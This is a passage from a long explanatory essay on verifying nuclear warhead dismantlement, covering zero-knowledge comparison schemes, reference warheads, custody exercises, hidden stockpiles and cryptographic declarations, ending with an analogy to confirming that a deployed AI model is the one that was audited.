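Higher neutron counts speed up the leak. The Princeton group estimated that detecting a 7% swap of tungsten for lead might take an Nmax of 32,000. At that level, a constant 1% bias would reach three standard deviations after only three measurements, because counting more neutrons makes the host's small mistakes easier to detect, along with subtle fakes.

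Such errors also cause false alarms. If all 367 detectors read 1% too high or too low at an Nmax of 1,191, a test set to reject 5% of genuine items would reject about half of them. Cryptographers deal with errors by repeating the exchange, which takes a computer seconds. The panel expected a warhead measurement to take tens of minutes to hours and thought it impractical to make many more than tens of measurements per object. With so few, one unexplained failure could cause a diplomatic crisis, so the panel wanted another way to tolerate faults.

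### Showing that the test can fail

An inspector who has only seen items pass has little evidence that the test works. If every container were empty and every detector preloaded to match, everything would pass. Marleau and colleagues therefore thought any system should have to be shown to reject a false item. They suggested letting the inspector supply an object that should fail and include it in the random assignment.

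But the inspector knows what that object is. Suppose the object lets through enough neutrons to make 2,000 bubbles at a detector, and the total comes to 3,800. The preload must have been 1,800, so with an Nmax of 5,000 the warhead contributes 3,200. By repeating this calculation for every detector, the inspector gets the complete image of the warhead. The panel did not settle how to share a negative result safely.

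Two checks could give the inspector some confidence that the test works. The Princeton procedure ends with a recheck of some detectors, which shows that they respond to neutrons. The two sides could also run the whole comparison on unclassified objects, as the Princeton group did with metal cubes, where a mismatch reveals nothing secret. This second check would be more convincing with bubble detectors than with a computer, because it is hard to see how a tube of gel could behave differently in front of a warhead. The inspector would still have to infer that a discrepancy inside a real warhead container would show up as clearly.

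### Ways to limit the damage

The panel's simplest remedy is to discard the detectors' positions. If the host tips all the detectors into a box before anyone reads them, a single bad total is still enough to reject an item, but the inspector can't assemble an image or follow one detector from one inspection to the next. If the generator failed, the inspector would still learn from the totals how many detectors had each preload, and so roughly how much of the item is thick and how much is thin. The panel did not know whether even an unexpected spread in the totals might reveal something sensitive.

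Separate dose monitors, like those in the 2016 protocol, can check the beam without anyone looking at the preloaded detectors. The Princeton group would also let the host commit to the results and check them for mistakes in private before releasing them. But the panel warned that a host allowed to withhold results would undermine the inspector's random choice. A host with one real item and one obvious fake has about a 3% chance of passing five rounds decided by coin toss. If it can blame one failure on a mistake and repeat that round, its chance rises to 7/64, or about 11%. The dose monitors could confirm a generator failure, but a claim that an item was misaligned would be harder to check without revealing where its parts were.

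The Princeton group argues that hosts will be deterred from cheating because a failed attempt leaks information. How well this works depends on whether the host cares more about protecting that information than about keeping the warheads.

### How well does the foil hide the item?

Kemp and colleagues wrote in 2016 that MIT's photon scheme could confirm a warhead "without revealing either its structure or composition", and described the foil's protection as "provably secure". Two years later, Vavrek and colleagues, who included two of the same researchers, conceded that MIT's scheme was not zero-knowledge. They called Princeton's scheme "essentially zero-knowledge".

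A secret preload cancels out the item's contribution to the counts. The secret foil only scales that contribution by an unknown factor, so with the foil the counts still depend on the item.

Even a single measurement reveals a limit on what the item contains. In the earlier example, 10,000 photons entered the item and the detectors recorded 1,200 counts. A foil's output levels off as it gets thicker. If no foil could turn more than 35% of the photons reaching it into counts, the item must have let through at least 34% of the photons that entered it, which limits how much of the isotope was in the beam.

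Several peaks from one isotope can reveal more. The output of a thin foil is roughly proportional to its thickness at every resonance, so the thickness cancels when the inspector divides one peak by another:

count 1 / count 2 ≈ (N₁μ₁ / N₂μ₂) × e^(−(μ₁ − μ₂)D).

N is the number of photons in the beam at each resonance and μ is how strongly the isotope absorbs them. The inspector can find out both, so only the item's thickness, D, is unknown. With a thick foil the cancellation fails, but two peaks still give two equations for two unknowns, and Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector might be able to solve them. Collins reached a similar conclusion from simulations, and in another MIT thesis William DeMaio reported successfully predicting both the foil's properties and the warhead's thickness in a one-dimensional scenario.

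To address this, Vavrek and colleagues propose putting plates of the same materials, in secret amounts, in the beam with the item. Any estimate then applies to the item and plates together, so it gives only an upper limit for the item. The foil would no longer have to be secret, so the inspector could check it more easily. The plates must stay the same for the reference item and the inspected item, and they absorb photons. With a plate that let through 40% of them, each measurement would take about two and a half times as long to collect the same number of resonance counts. The researchers left the plates out of their experiment to keep the beam strong.

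The smooth background under the peaks, which contains most of the recorded photons, might also leak information. It barely differed between genuine items and lead fakes measured on the same day, which suggests that it carries little information about isotopes, but Vavrek and colleagues call a thorough analysis a vital next step. They also propose electronics that would discard everything except one peak per isotope. This would deal with both the background and the multiple peaks, but it would also bring back a simple information barrier.

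The slow-neutron scheme also lets inspectors work out upper limits on the item's mass and isotopes. Engel and Danagoulian calculate that an encrypting foil containing a kilogram or two of plutonium would make those limits too loose for an inspector to learn anything new from them. Whether a limit is loose enough depends on what a rival already knows and on the real design, so Vavrek and colleagues want nuclear weapons laboratories to assess the security of any such scheme before a treaty relies on it.

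## How can inspectors know that the first reference warhead is real?

All the comparison schemes assume that the reference item is a real warhead. Marleau and colleagues, the Sandia-led panel that reviewed the Princeton protocol, pointed out that even if every item a host had ever declared were identical, they could all be equivalent to an empty container. Glaser and colleagues assume in an endnote to the Princeton group's 2012 paper that somebody has already confirmed the reference. MIT's photon group called this confirmation an open question. Marleau told R&D World that Sandia's imager can confirm that two objects are identical, but that the parties would still have to agree on a "golden" warhead as the reference.

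In a slide presentation, Marleau and colleagues considered four options for the reference warhead. Inspectors could do without one, accept one based on its history, draw one at random from deployed weapons, or test one with a technical method that both sides trust. The empty containers rule out the first option. About the technical test, the presenters asked, "are we kicking the can?" If a test could confirm the reference warhead, it could presumably confirm every other item too, and nobody would need a reference.

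Inspectors need to confirm the reference warhead only once for each type, so the two sides might accept a test that was too slow or too intrusive to repeat on thousands of items. For example, an attribute test behind an information barrier would rule out an empty container or a lump of lead, but not a plutonium ingot.

The slides also suggest a more drastic test, in which the host would take some of the drawn warheads apart and show that the explosives go off. An inspector could then trust the others because the host didn't know which ones would be tested, much as Bob trusted the pair of buckets he had not opened. But unlike Bob's nine open pairs, which held only random numbers, an open warhead would show its design. The host would therefore have to do the work out of sight, and a successful explosion would show only that the object had contained explosives.

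### Drawing warheads from missiles

Most researchers prefer the random draw, which is older than the zero-knowledge schemes. In *Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information*, Fetter and Cochran (1991) first considered having inspectors pick every warhead for dismantlement at its deployment site and seal it there. They rejected this as tedious and thought the host could still replace 10 or 20% of the warheads with decoys.

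In the plan they preferred, the host lists every site where it deploys or stores a given type of warhead. Inspectors visit several of these sites at short notice and choose about ten warheads at random. Each one travels to the dismantlement site in a tagged and sealed container. Inspectors check the seals there, and a machine behind an information barrier measures the warheads' gamma rays and tests whether the ten match. The host can then bring in the rest of its warheads whenever it likes, and the machine compares each one with the ten.

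Later proposals would take the reference warhead from a missile. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that an inspector make an unannounced visit to a random launch site and pick a warhead from an intercontinental missile on active duty. Glaser and colleagues would also let the inspector choose a warhead from the front section of a ballistic missile. The argument is that a state relies on these weapons to deter attack and would not put fakes on them. New START set a precedent for short visits to missile bases, where its inspectors counted deployed warheads, according to DeLand (2013) in *Future Verification Challenges for Nuclear Arms Reductions*.

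How much a draw proves depends on how many fakes the host is willing to deploy. If a share f of the deployed warheads are fakes and the inspector draws k of them from a large force, the chance that all k are fakes is

f^k.

Any draw that mixes fakes with real warheads should reveal the host's cheating, because the items won't match. The table shows the possible results of drawing five warheads, assuming all the fakes are alike and the measurement always detects a mismatch.

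| Share of fakes | All five fake | All five real | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 59% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% | 94% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 99% | 95% | almost 0 | 5% |

A host that replaced half its warheads with fakes would almost certainly fail to get one accepted as the reference, but a host that replaced 90% would probably succeed, with a 59% chance. Drawing ten warheads, as Fetter and Cochran suggested, would cut that chance to 35%. The inspector would have to draw 29 to get it below 5%.

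Genuine warheads vary a little, and Fetter and Cochran worried that a host might mix fakes into the reference set to make the natural variation look larger than it is, which would loosen the tolerance for every later item. They proposed that the machine split the reference set into groups in every possible way and warn the inspector if any two groups differed significantly.

#### What the host would give up

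If 90% of its deployed warheads were fake, a host at New START's limit of 1,550 would have only 155 real ones on its missiles and bombers. That would be an enormous risk for a state that thinks it needs the other 1,395. The host would be less ready to use its weapons, but it would still own the real warheads it had replaced, perhaps in a bunker.

The host would also have to replace fewer deployed warheads with fakes if it cheated on only one type. Each type needs its own reference, so only the share of fakes within that type matters. If the 1,550 warheads came in five types of 310 each, replacing 90% of one type would take 279 fakes, or 18% of the deployed force. The host could then keep its stored warheads of that type and dismantle fakes in their place.

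Marleau and colleagues also warn that the host might have installed a fake beforehand for the inspector to find. This is easy if the inspector takes one warhead from a missile the host has chosen. They suggest choosing several warheads from a large group, such as a whole missile field, and showing that they match. They left the numbers to later research.

A host could still fill a whole missile field with fakes before the visit. Negotiating a treaty takes years, and short notice doesn't help if the fakes have been in place for months. The host could then put the real warheads back on the missiles once the inspector had left with the references. To counter this, the inspector can keep drawing warheads in later years. If the host had put the real warheads back, the first later draw would probably not match the fake references. If it had left the fakes in place, each further draw would be another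 chance to find a real one. With five warheads drawn at the start and five more in each of the next five years, a host with 90% fakes would go undetected about 4% of the time, and only a tenth of its declared force would be real during those years.

This also burdens an honest host, because every warhead drawn comes off a weapon that was ready for use. Drawing ten from each of five types would take about 3% of a force of 1,550, but drawing just ten would take a fifth of a force of fifty. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, describes a related burden in the foreword to *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024), a study from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Because arms control has to be reciprocal, she argues, the US Air Force and Navy would have to accept at their own bases whatever Washington asked of Russian ones.

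#### Warheads that no missile carries

The argument from deterrence fails for warheads in storage. Pomper and colleagues note that both the United States and Russia have declared that all their tactical warheads are in central storage, so inspectors could not choose a reference warhead from a deployed missile. Perry cites an American government estimate that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads. Retired types also have no deployed warheads to choose from.

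An inspector could still pick a warhead at random from a bunker, as Fetter and Cochran's plan allows. But storing a fake in a bunker hardly reduces the host's readiness, so f could be close to 1, and a random pick would then be weak evidence that the warhead is real. Measurement is also harder because, as DeLand points out, warheads in storage come in many kinds of container, often with other radioactive sources nearby.

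### Keeping the reference item for later tests

After the two sides agree on a reference item, they have to look after it. In a conference paper, Marleau and colleagues note that the Princeton protocol needs the reference warhead at every later measurement, and that the inspector must still be sure where it came from. By assigning detectors at random, the inspector shows only that the objects present that day are alike.

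Fetter and Cochran expected the two superpowers to dismantle between 10,000 and 50,000 warheads over several decades. A complete warhead of each type might therefore have to stay intact and under seal for that long, and a cheating host would have a reason to swap it for a fake.

Keeping several references in different places would reduce this risk, because a broken seal on one would matter less if the others were intact and still matched each other. Marleau told R&D World that authenticity transfers from the golden warhead to any object that matches it, so a newly inspected item could also replace an aging reference. But small differences could add up. If each replacement were 1% weaker than the one before, and the test tolerated that, the tenth would be almost 10% weaker than the original.

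The Sandia panel asked whether a protocol could instead show that an item inspected today matches the reference as it was on the day both sides accepted it. The panel thought this would make the scheme much more practical, and wanted either a method for doing it or a proof that none exists.

The punched-card template of Glaser and colleagues is a partial answer. It works like this:

1. The host measures a warhead in private and punches the twelve numbers of its template into a card, along with some random padding.
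2. A machine reads the card and displays its hash, which would change if anybody altered a single hole. The inspector writes it down.
3. The machine measures the reference item that the inspector has chosen. If the item matches the card, both sides accept the card.
4. At each later inspection, the machine displays the hash again, and the inspector checks that it is the same before the machine measures anything.

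The reference item is needed only once, in step 3. Templates are short, so without padding, an inspector who knew roughly what a warhead emits could try likely templates on a computer until one produced the right hash. The card has room for 288 bits of template and 208 bits of padding, which makes such guessing infeasible.

The group tried the comparison on a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball. It measured the ball 100 times and compared each measurement with a stored template. All 100 results fell within a limit that a genuine item should exceed about once in 1,000 tests.

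This means guarding a machine instead of a warhead. A rigged machine could display the agreed hash while reading a different card, so the inspector has to trust the electronics. MIT's foil method might not need the secret file. The inspector could keep the masked spectrum of the reference item while the two sides kept the foil under joint seal. But MIT's beam drifted noticeably overnight, and the measurements of the reference item and later warheads might be years apart.

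### Seals and cameras in practice

Any of these arrangements needs a chain of custody, at least from the missile to the first measurement. The most realistic public tests come from the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which began in late 2014 and by 2022 involved experts from 30 countries, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022). France and Germany ran two exercises, called NuDiVe, for the partnership at Jülich, a German research centre. About 30 experts from 13 countries took part in the first, in September 2019, according to the Global Partnership, an international programme against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

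The second exercise took place in April 2022, and the University of Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes it. Experts from 11 countries played hosts and inspectors in Ipindovia, an invented state cutting its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500. The "warhead" was a radioactive source that imitated about 50 grams of plutonium. The hosts pretended to dismantle it, and the inspectors had to make sure no material went missing.

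They had adhesive seals, an electronic seal with a loop of optical fibre, five cameras in view of one another, and a portal that detected radioactive material leaving the area. They also had TRIS, the American template machine, which they used in this exercise to confirm that an object was still the same one, whatever it was. Custody of a reference item requires the same confirmation.

The inspection failed on the fourth day. After the mock dismantlement, the hosts were supposed to seal the container of nuclear material at once, in the same room. They proposed doing it in the equipment room instead, and the inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader. So the unsealed container went into a room that nobody had checked for radioactive material or hiding places, with one inspector watching. One of the room's two cameras then froze. The terminal for the electronic seal also broke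 down, and the hosts brought in a spare that nobody had declared authenticated.

The next day, the inspectors said they could not confirm the dismantlement because they couldn't rule out that somebody had removed material. The hosts were confident that nobody had. The inspectors made a TRIS template of the sealed container only after the gap, so it could have revealed a later swap but not what had happened while the container was open.

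The exercise probably makes custody look harder than it would be for trained teams. The pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand, and the evaluators found that several participants were new to verification and did not know the procedures well. A reference item is also easier to guard than a warhead being dismantled, because its container can stay shut. But it would need guarding for years, and cameras and terminals will fail in that time. A template made as soon as the reference arrived would let inspectors measure the item again after a camera failure and check whether it still matched.

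*Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*, from the American non-profit NTI, presents the NuDiVe exercises as a demonstration that states with and without nuclear weapons can build a disarmament process with credible verification. The exercises show that teams from both groups of states can work together, but they did not test the choice of a reference warhead, because everyone accepted from the start that the object was a warhead.

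### Following the warhead's history

Inspectors don't need a reference warhead if they are only confirming that no warheads are present. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes a model inspection of this kind, which the institute staged at a Swiss army site on 8 March 2023. It tested an approach in which states take nuclear weapons off their delivery systems and inspectors confirm that none are present. But inspectors can't tell from an empty site whether the host has destroyed a warhead or moved it.

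Pomper and colleagues also do not identify warheads by what they are made of, and rely instead on the distinctive way militaries handle them. Militaries keep warheads at a limited number of guarded sites and move them along planned routes, using vehicles and lifting gear certified for the purpose. A state could declare this whole network to its treaty partner, which could then check that warheads stay inside it.

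Each warhead would have a "passport" listing its movements, inspections, escorts and changes of status, taken from the databases both countries already keep. The host would at first give the inspector only hashes of the entries. The inspector could later challenge an entry, and the host would have to reveal it and show that it matches its hash.

Sensors on trucks, railcars, forklifts and gates would provide a second record. They would not go on the warheads themselves, because attaching anything to a warhead would break safety and security rules. If a passport shows that a warhead moved from a truck to a train at a certain time, the truck's sensor should show the right route, and the sensors on the truck door, the forklift and the railcar should all have recorded activity at that time. The sensors would not transmit, and inspectors would see the data at least 30 days later, so nobody could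 use the data to target a warhead in transit. Pomper and colleagues found a commercial route sensor for about $50, so equipping 2,000 trucks would cost around $100,000, not counting the work needed to make the sensors tamper-proof.

This would be cheap and would reveal nothing about warhead design, but the sensors record only how a container is handled, not what is in it. If soldiers moved a container of scrap metal with the right forklift, at the right time and under the right guard, the record would look the same as for a real warhead. The study offers neutron and cosmic-ray detectors inside the trucks as an option but rates them as more intrusive. They would show that something like a warhead was on board, which is far weaker evidence than a comparison with a reference. Both cheating scenarios that Pomper and colleagues work through involve undeclared warheads, not a fake in place of a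 declared one.

Perry gives a reason to expect the records to be honest. A state that kept a second, false set of records on its warheads would risk losing track of a real one, and foreign intelligence might notice the inconsistencies. These risks discourage cheating but don't rule it out, since a host might accept them for a few dozen fakes.

The passports may be most useful for choosing a reference item, especially among tactical warheads, where a random draw proves little. An inspector in a storage bunker could challenge the histories of several warheads and pick one whose past movements match other evidence. Some of that evidence may exist for Russian warheads, because the United States helped secure Russian storage sites between 1995 and 2013, and Russia gave it data on warhead shipments 30 days after they took place.

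The early part of each passport is the weakest, because the host writes it alone and commits to it all at once when the exchange begins. The host could therefore invent a history for a fake. Later entries would be much harder to invent, because they would have to match the sensor data and any satellite observations. The record would be stronger evidence if the data exchange began several years before anyone needed to choose a reference.

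## Does checking individual warheads show that a stockpile declaration is complete?

Testing the objects on a host's list cannot show that the list is complete. With a trustworthy reference warhead and a good test, an inspector can establish that an object is a warhead, but a treaty that limits whole arsenals also requires the host to show that it has no unlisted warheads.

Suppose a state owns 1,200 warheads, declares 1,000 and hides 200. Every declared warhead is genuine, so every one passes, whether the inspector tests 20 or all 1,000. An honest state with only 1,000 warheads would produce the same results. An inspector who put the chance of a hidden stock at 30% before the tests should therefore still put it at 30% afterwards.

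The comparison schemes address a different kind of cheating, which can also leave 200 real warheads in a warehouse. Here the state owns 1,000 warheads and declares them all, but 200 of the objects it presents for dismantlement are fakes. If the inspector picks 20 objects at random and the test always detects a fake, the chance of missing all the fakes is about 0.8^20, or 1%.

A hidden stock matters more as the declared arsenal shrinks. If a state declares 1,000 warheads and hides 200, its force is a fifth larger than declared. If both sides had cut their arsenals to 100, the same 200 would give the cheating state three times the agreed number.

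### What New START left uncounted

A full declaration would cover much more than any past treaty did. New START, which expired in February 2026, counted the warheads mounted on each deployed missile but treated each heavy bomber as carrying one, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The bombers were equipped to carry 6 to 20 warheads each, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2010).

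The table gives estimates for 2026 by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*.

| Warheads | Russia | United States | Counted by New START? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed strategic | 1,796 | 1,670 | Yes, but one per bomber |
| Deployed tactical | 0 | 100 | No |
| In reserve, strategic and tactical | 2,604 | 1,930 | No |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,020 | 1,342 | No |
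| Total | 5,420 | 5,042 | |

By these figures, about 7,000 warheads, two-thirds of the two arsenals, were in categories that the treaty did not cover. Outsiders know least about some of those categories. The table's Russian reserve includes 1,794 tactical warheads, but the American government's estimate is 1,000 to 2,000, a range too wide to show whether a declaration of 1,200 had left any out.

Washington now wants a treaty to cover tactical weapons. In February, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, criticised New START for omitting them and called Russia's lead an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. On 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or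 More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), writes that there are still no negotiations in any format. He wants the nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and to add no warheads to existing strategic delivery systems.

In one case study, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2025) imagines a state that limits its silo-based missiles without a treaty partner and commits to an encrypted declaration. Public random numbers then select silos, the state shows that they are empty, and anyone can check with satellite images. This should work because silos do not move and satellites can see them, so the state cannot easily leave one off the list. Outsiders have no comparable way to list warheads in storage.

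### Looking for warheads that are not on the list

The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) is still one of the most detailed public studies of hidden stocks. It found that satellites can easily recognise purpose-built weapon bunkers, so inspectors could ask to visit any that a host had left out of its declaration. But a host that wanted to hide warheads would probably use something like an ordinary warehouse. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of warheads, and even without shielding, their radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres. The Council judged that satellites and other remote surveillance would probably have a low chance of finding such a store.

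The Council considered an informant the surest way to find undeclared warheads. A treaty could make people more likely to inform by requiring each state to outlaw taking part in violations, oblige citizens to report them and protect those who do. The Council could not estimate how likely an informant was to come forward, and neither could a cheating host, who could never be certain that everyone involved would stay silent.

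If every declared warhead carried a tag, finding a single untagged warhead would be direct evidence of a violation. Without tags, the host could say that it had just moved the warhead and not yet updated its list.

Inspectors who reach a suspect building need to confirm that the containers inside hold no warheads. New START used a simple version of this check for objects on missiles that the host said were not nuclear. Inspectors measured neutrons, which reveal plutonium but would miss a weapon containing only uranium. *Ceci N’est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of the Swiss exercise in Menzingen, where inspectors used a neutron detector in two bunkers and a gamma-ray detector in two others. The organisers had put a radioactive source in one bunker of each pair, and the inspectors did not know which.

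| Detector | Contents of container | Counts | Alarm level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron | Californium source | 4,485 | 28 | Correct alarm |
| Neutron | Nothing | 45 | 28 | False alarm |
| Gamma | Depleted uranium | 1,744 | 52 | Correct alarm |
| Gamma | Nothing | 130 (plutonium range) | 146 | Passed, narrowly |

The equipment detected both sources easily but was less reliable on the empty containers. Neutrons from the californium had leaked into the bunker next door. Because nobody could move the containers, the inspectors had measured the natural background outside, so the alarm level did not allow for the leak. After the sources were removed, the count in the empty bunker fell from 45 to 1.5. In the gamma test, the detector faced a wall for the background measurement and the doors for the inspection, which probably explains the 7% difference that nearly set off the alarm.

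An honest host could clear up false alarms like these by moving the container and measuring again. Missed warheads are a bigger problem. Lepowsky and colleagues warn that a host could hide a radioactive source nearby during the background measurement, which would raise the threshold for an alarm. The host could also store nuclear components separately from the rest of the weapon in places inspectors may not enter, so the parties would have to agree on how small an object inspectors may check. Absence measurements also can't detect warheads in containers that inspectors don't reach.

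### Accounting for plutonium and uranium

Warheads are easy to hide, but their plutonium and uranium came from large plants that kept records. If inspectors can work out how much a state has made, they can subtract what it used in tests, lost in waste or burned in reactors, and compare the rest with what it declares. A declaration smaller than the calculated amount would point to hidden material.

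The National Research Council expected the margin of error to be at least 2% for plutonium and 4% for highly enriched uranium. The American government's own estimate of the plutonium it has acquired exceeds what it can account for by 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5% of production. The IAEA considers 8 kilograms of plutonium enough for a first weapon, so the gap is equivalent to about 350 weapons.

Inspectors can check the records against physical evidence. In a reactor with a graphite core, the neutrons that make plutonium also change the isotopes of impurities in the graphite, such as titanium, so a sample of the graphite indicates how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime, with a reported error as low as 2%. Russia made nearly all its plutonium in 13 such reactors. Uranium production is harder to check because the evidence is in the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. The United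 States alone had about 500,000 tons of it, from many kinds of production, and the Council doubted that measuring it all would give a useful answer.

With a 2% margin, a host could confidently hide only about a fifth of the margin, or 0.4% of the stock. The Council defined the margin as two standard errors, so if the inspectors estimate a stock of 100 tonnes, the margin is 2 tonnes and the standard error is 1 tonne. Suppose they raise an alarm when the declared amount falls more than 2 tonnes below their estimate. A host hiding x tonnes escapes if the inspectors' random error is less than 2 − x tonnes. A host hiding 0.4 tonnes therefore escapes about 94% of the time, while one hiding 2 tonnes escapes only half the time.

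On that basis, the Council judged that Russia or the United States could hide material for several hundred weapons without being detected through the accounts. Britain, France and China could each hide enough for one or two dozen, and India, Israel and Pakistan enough for one or two at most. These figures are two decades old and assume that nobody leaks the secret and that the records show no sign of forgery.

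South Africa's case shows how well accounting can work with full cooperation. After dismantling its six weapons, the country gave the IAEA its production records and access to former staff. The agency recalculated the enrichment plant's daily output and found no evidence of missing material, with an uncertainty of less than 25 kilograms, about 5% of the declared stock. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium enough for one weapon. The Council expected much more difficulty with the larger and older programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers.

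Accounting for plutonium also requires information that the comparison schemes keep secret. Suppose the state with 200 hidden warheads has made 1,200 units of plutonium and puts one unit in each warhead. An inspector who knows the total can't tell that any is missing without knowing how much is in the 1,000 declared warheads, because 1.2 units in each would account for all of it. A zero-knowledge comparison shows that the warheads match one another but hides how much plutonium they contain.

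Dismantlement can supply the missing number. If the host takes apart 500 warheads and hands over 500 units of plutonium, and the comparison shows that the other 500 warheads match the dismantled ones, the inspector can infer that the remaining warheads hold another 500 units and that 200 are unaccounted for. In this case, checking individual warheads helps expose a false declaration, but the inspector also learns the average amount of plutonium in a warhead, which the nuclear powers treat as highly classified.

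The accounts would have to include components as well as warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States stores about 20,000 plutonium pits from dismantled weapons, roughly four times its number of intact warheads.

### Committing to a list before opening it

Even an honest state may refuse to hand over a full list at the outset, because a list of storage sites is also a list of targets. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, suggested that nuclear states commit to their inventories early and reveal them later. Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, worked out a version for North Korea:

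1. The host lays a grid over a map of the country. With points about a mile apart, North Korea needs 151,200 of them, of which perhaps 100 to 200 would have a site to declare.
2. For each point, the host writes a record of what is there, or a record that nothing is. It adds random padding, as on the punched cards, and computes the record's hash.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results, until a single hash remains. The host gives this one number to the other side.
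4. To open a site, the host reveals its record and the 18 other hashes needed to recompute the final number. If the numbers agree, the record was in the original declaration. The other sites stay secret.

A record can have layers, letting the host reveal, for example, a site's location and status first and the number of warheads there just before an inspection.

The escrow makes it harder for a host to change its declaration later, because the host must decide at the start what to include, without knowing what foreign intelligence has found. Otherwise, it could wait to see which sites the inspectors already knew about and declare only those. If the inspectors suspect a place, they name the coordinates, and the host has to show what it recorded there. If it recorded nothing, the proposal calls for a special inspection. The challenge does tell the host what the inspectors suspect, and it works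 only if the host lets them in.

A state that falsifies inventories at listed sites also risks being caught. If 10 of 150 listed sites hold more warheads than their records show, inspectors who open 20 sites at random have a 77% chance of including at least one of the ten, though they would still have to find the extra warheads there. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might insist on choosing the order in which sites are opened, and it could then leave those with false records until last.

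An undeclared site stays hidden until somebody suspects it. The host has recorded that grid point as empty, and the cryptography guarantees only that the host cannot change the record. Visiting random grid points would hardly help. With ten hidden sites, inspectors who visited 1,000 random points would have about a 6% chance of reaching at least one.

### Proving that the records follow the rules

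In their 2025 paper, Perry and Daniil Zhukov apply similar tools to the warhead passports that Pomper and colleagues proposed. The host sends the hash of each new entry with a zero-knowledge proof that the entry follows the treaty's rules. The rules might specify how long a journey may take, which operations may follow one another, or where operations may happen. The other side can check the proof without seeing the entry.

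The system is practical to run. In tests, the host's computer took about 37 minutes to produce each proof, and checking one took about 23 milliseconds. Every entry contains the hash of the one before, so a host cannot change a warhead's earlier records without detection. The hashes combine an American standard with a Russian one and remain secure as long as either standard does.

A host would find it hard to invent an impossible history. In the paper's example, a blizzard delays a Russian train carrying a warhead beyond the agreed time. Russia cannot prove that the journey followed the rules, so it has to flag and explain an exception. The United States can then accept the explanation or ask for an investigation.

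But the proofs cover only warheads entered in the database. In the example of the 200 hidden warheads, the other 1,000 have passports, so every proof is still valid. The system also hides how many warheads it tracks until challenges reveal which entries belong together, so under a treaty with a numerical limit, the host would need to open enough entries to establish a total. The paper's abstract proposes monitoring "without intrusive physical inspections", but a later section says that on-site inspections will also be needed.

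Passports could still provide a clue to an omission. If satellite images showed what looked like a warhead convoy and the host had sent no entry for that time, inspectors would have reason to ask questions. But a careful host would avoid such convoys. The National Research Council thought a state could move hidden warheads in ordinary commercial trucks without an escort, and replace their batteries and tritium without attracting attention.

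## Can an AI model in use be shown to be the one that was audited?

AI auditors have a problem much like the warhead inspector's. They test a model, for example to see how readily it helps with dangerous requests, and publish the result. The company that runs the model, the provider, then sells access to it over the internet. Users receive answers to their requests but can't see which model wrote them.

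Here the audited model is the reference item, and the model that answers users is the inspected item. The secret is the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine its answers. A provider guards them because anyone with a copy could run the model. The provider also has a motive to switch models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a smaller or compressed model costs less to run, and that a busy provider might send some requests to another model to spread the load.

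### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI model is a file, and copies of a file are identical, whereas two warheads of the same type always differ a little. An auditor can hash the audited weights and compare the result with the hash of any other copy. If a single digit has changed, the hashes differ. This comparison needs no beam, tolerance or choice of angles. The hash also keeps the weights secret without the random padding that the punched-card template needed, because nobody could guess billions of numbers.

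Such an exact test also rejects harmless changes. Providers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which changes the hash completely but the behaviour only slightly. In tests by Cai and colleagues, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and a compressed version scored 77.8%. The auditor and the provider must decide whether those count as the same model, much as treaty partners must decide how much genuine warheads may differ.

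The bigger difficulty is that a hash identifies a file but doesn't show which file produced an answer. A warhead stays in its container while inspectors measure it, but a provider can choose a different model for every request, and could keep the audited file on disk while running a different one.

Running the audited model on the same request and comparing answers can't confirm that it is the model in use, because the same model can give different answers on different runs, even with the deliberate randomness turned off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. In a large model the order depends on the hardware and on how many other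 requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words comes next, and the answers diverge from there.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different answers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to commercial services running two public models, and none of the results exactly matched those from their own copies.

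### Proving that an answer came from the committed weights

Zero-knowledge proofs get round this problem by proving the calculation itself. The general procedure is:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the weights, and the auditor checks that it matches the model under test.
2. For each request, the provider runs the model and keeps the intermediate results.
3. The provider computes a proof that the committed weights, applied to this request, give this answer.
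4. The user checks the proof against the published hash without seeing the weights.

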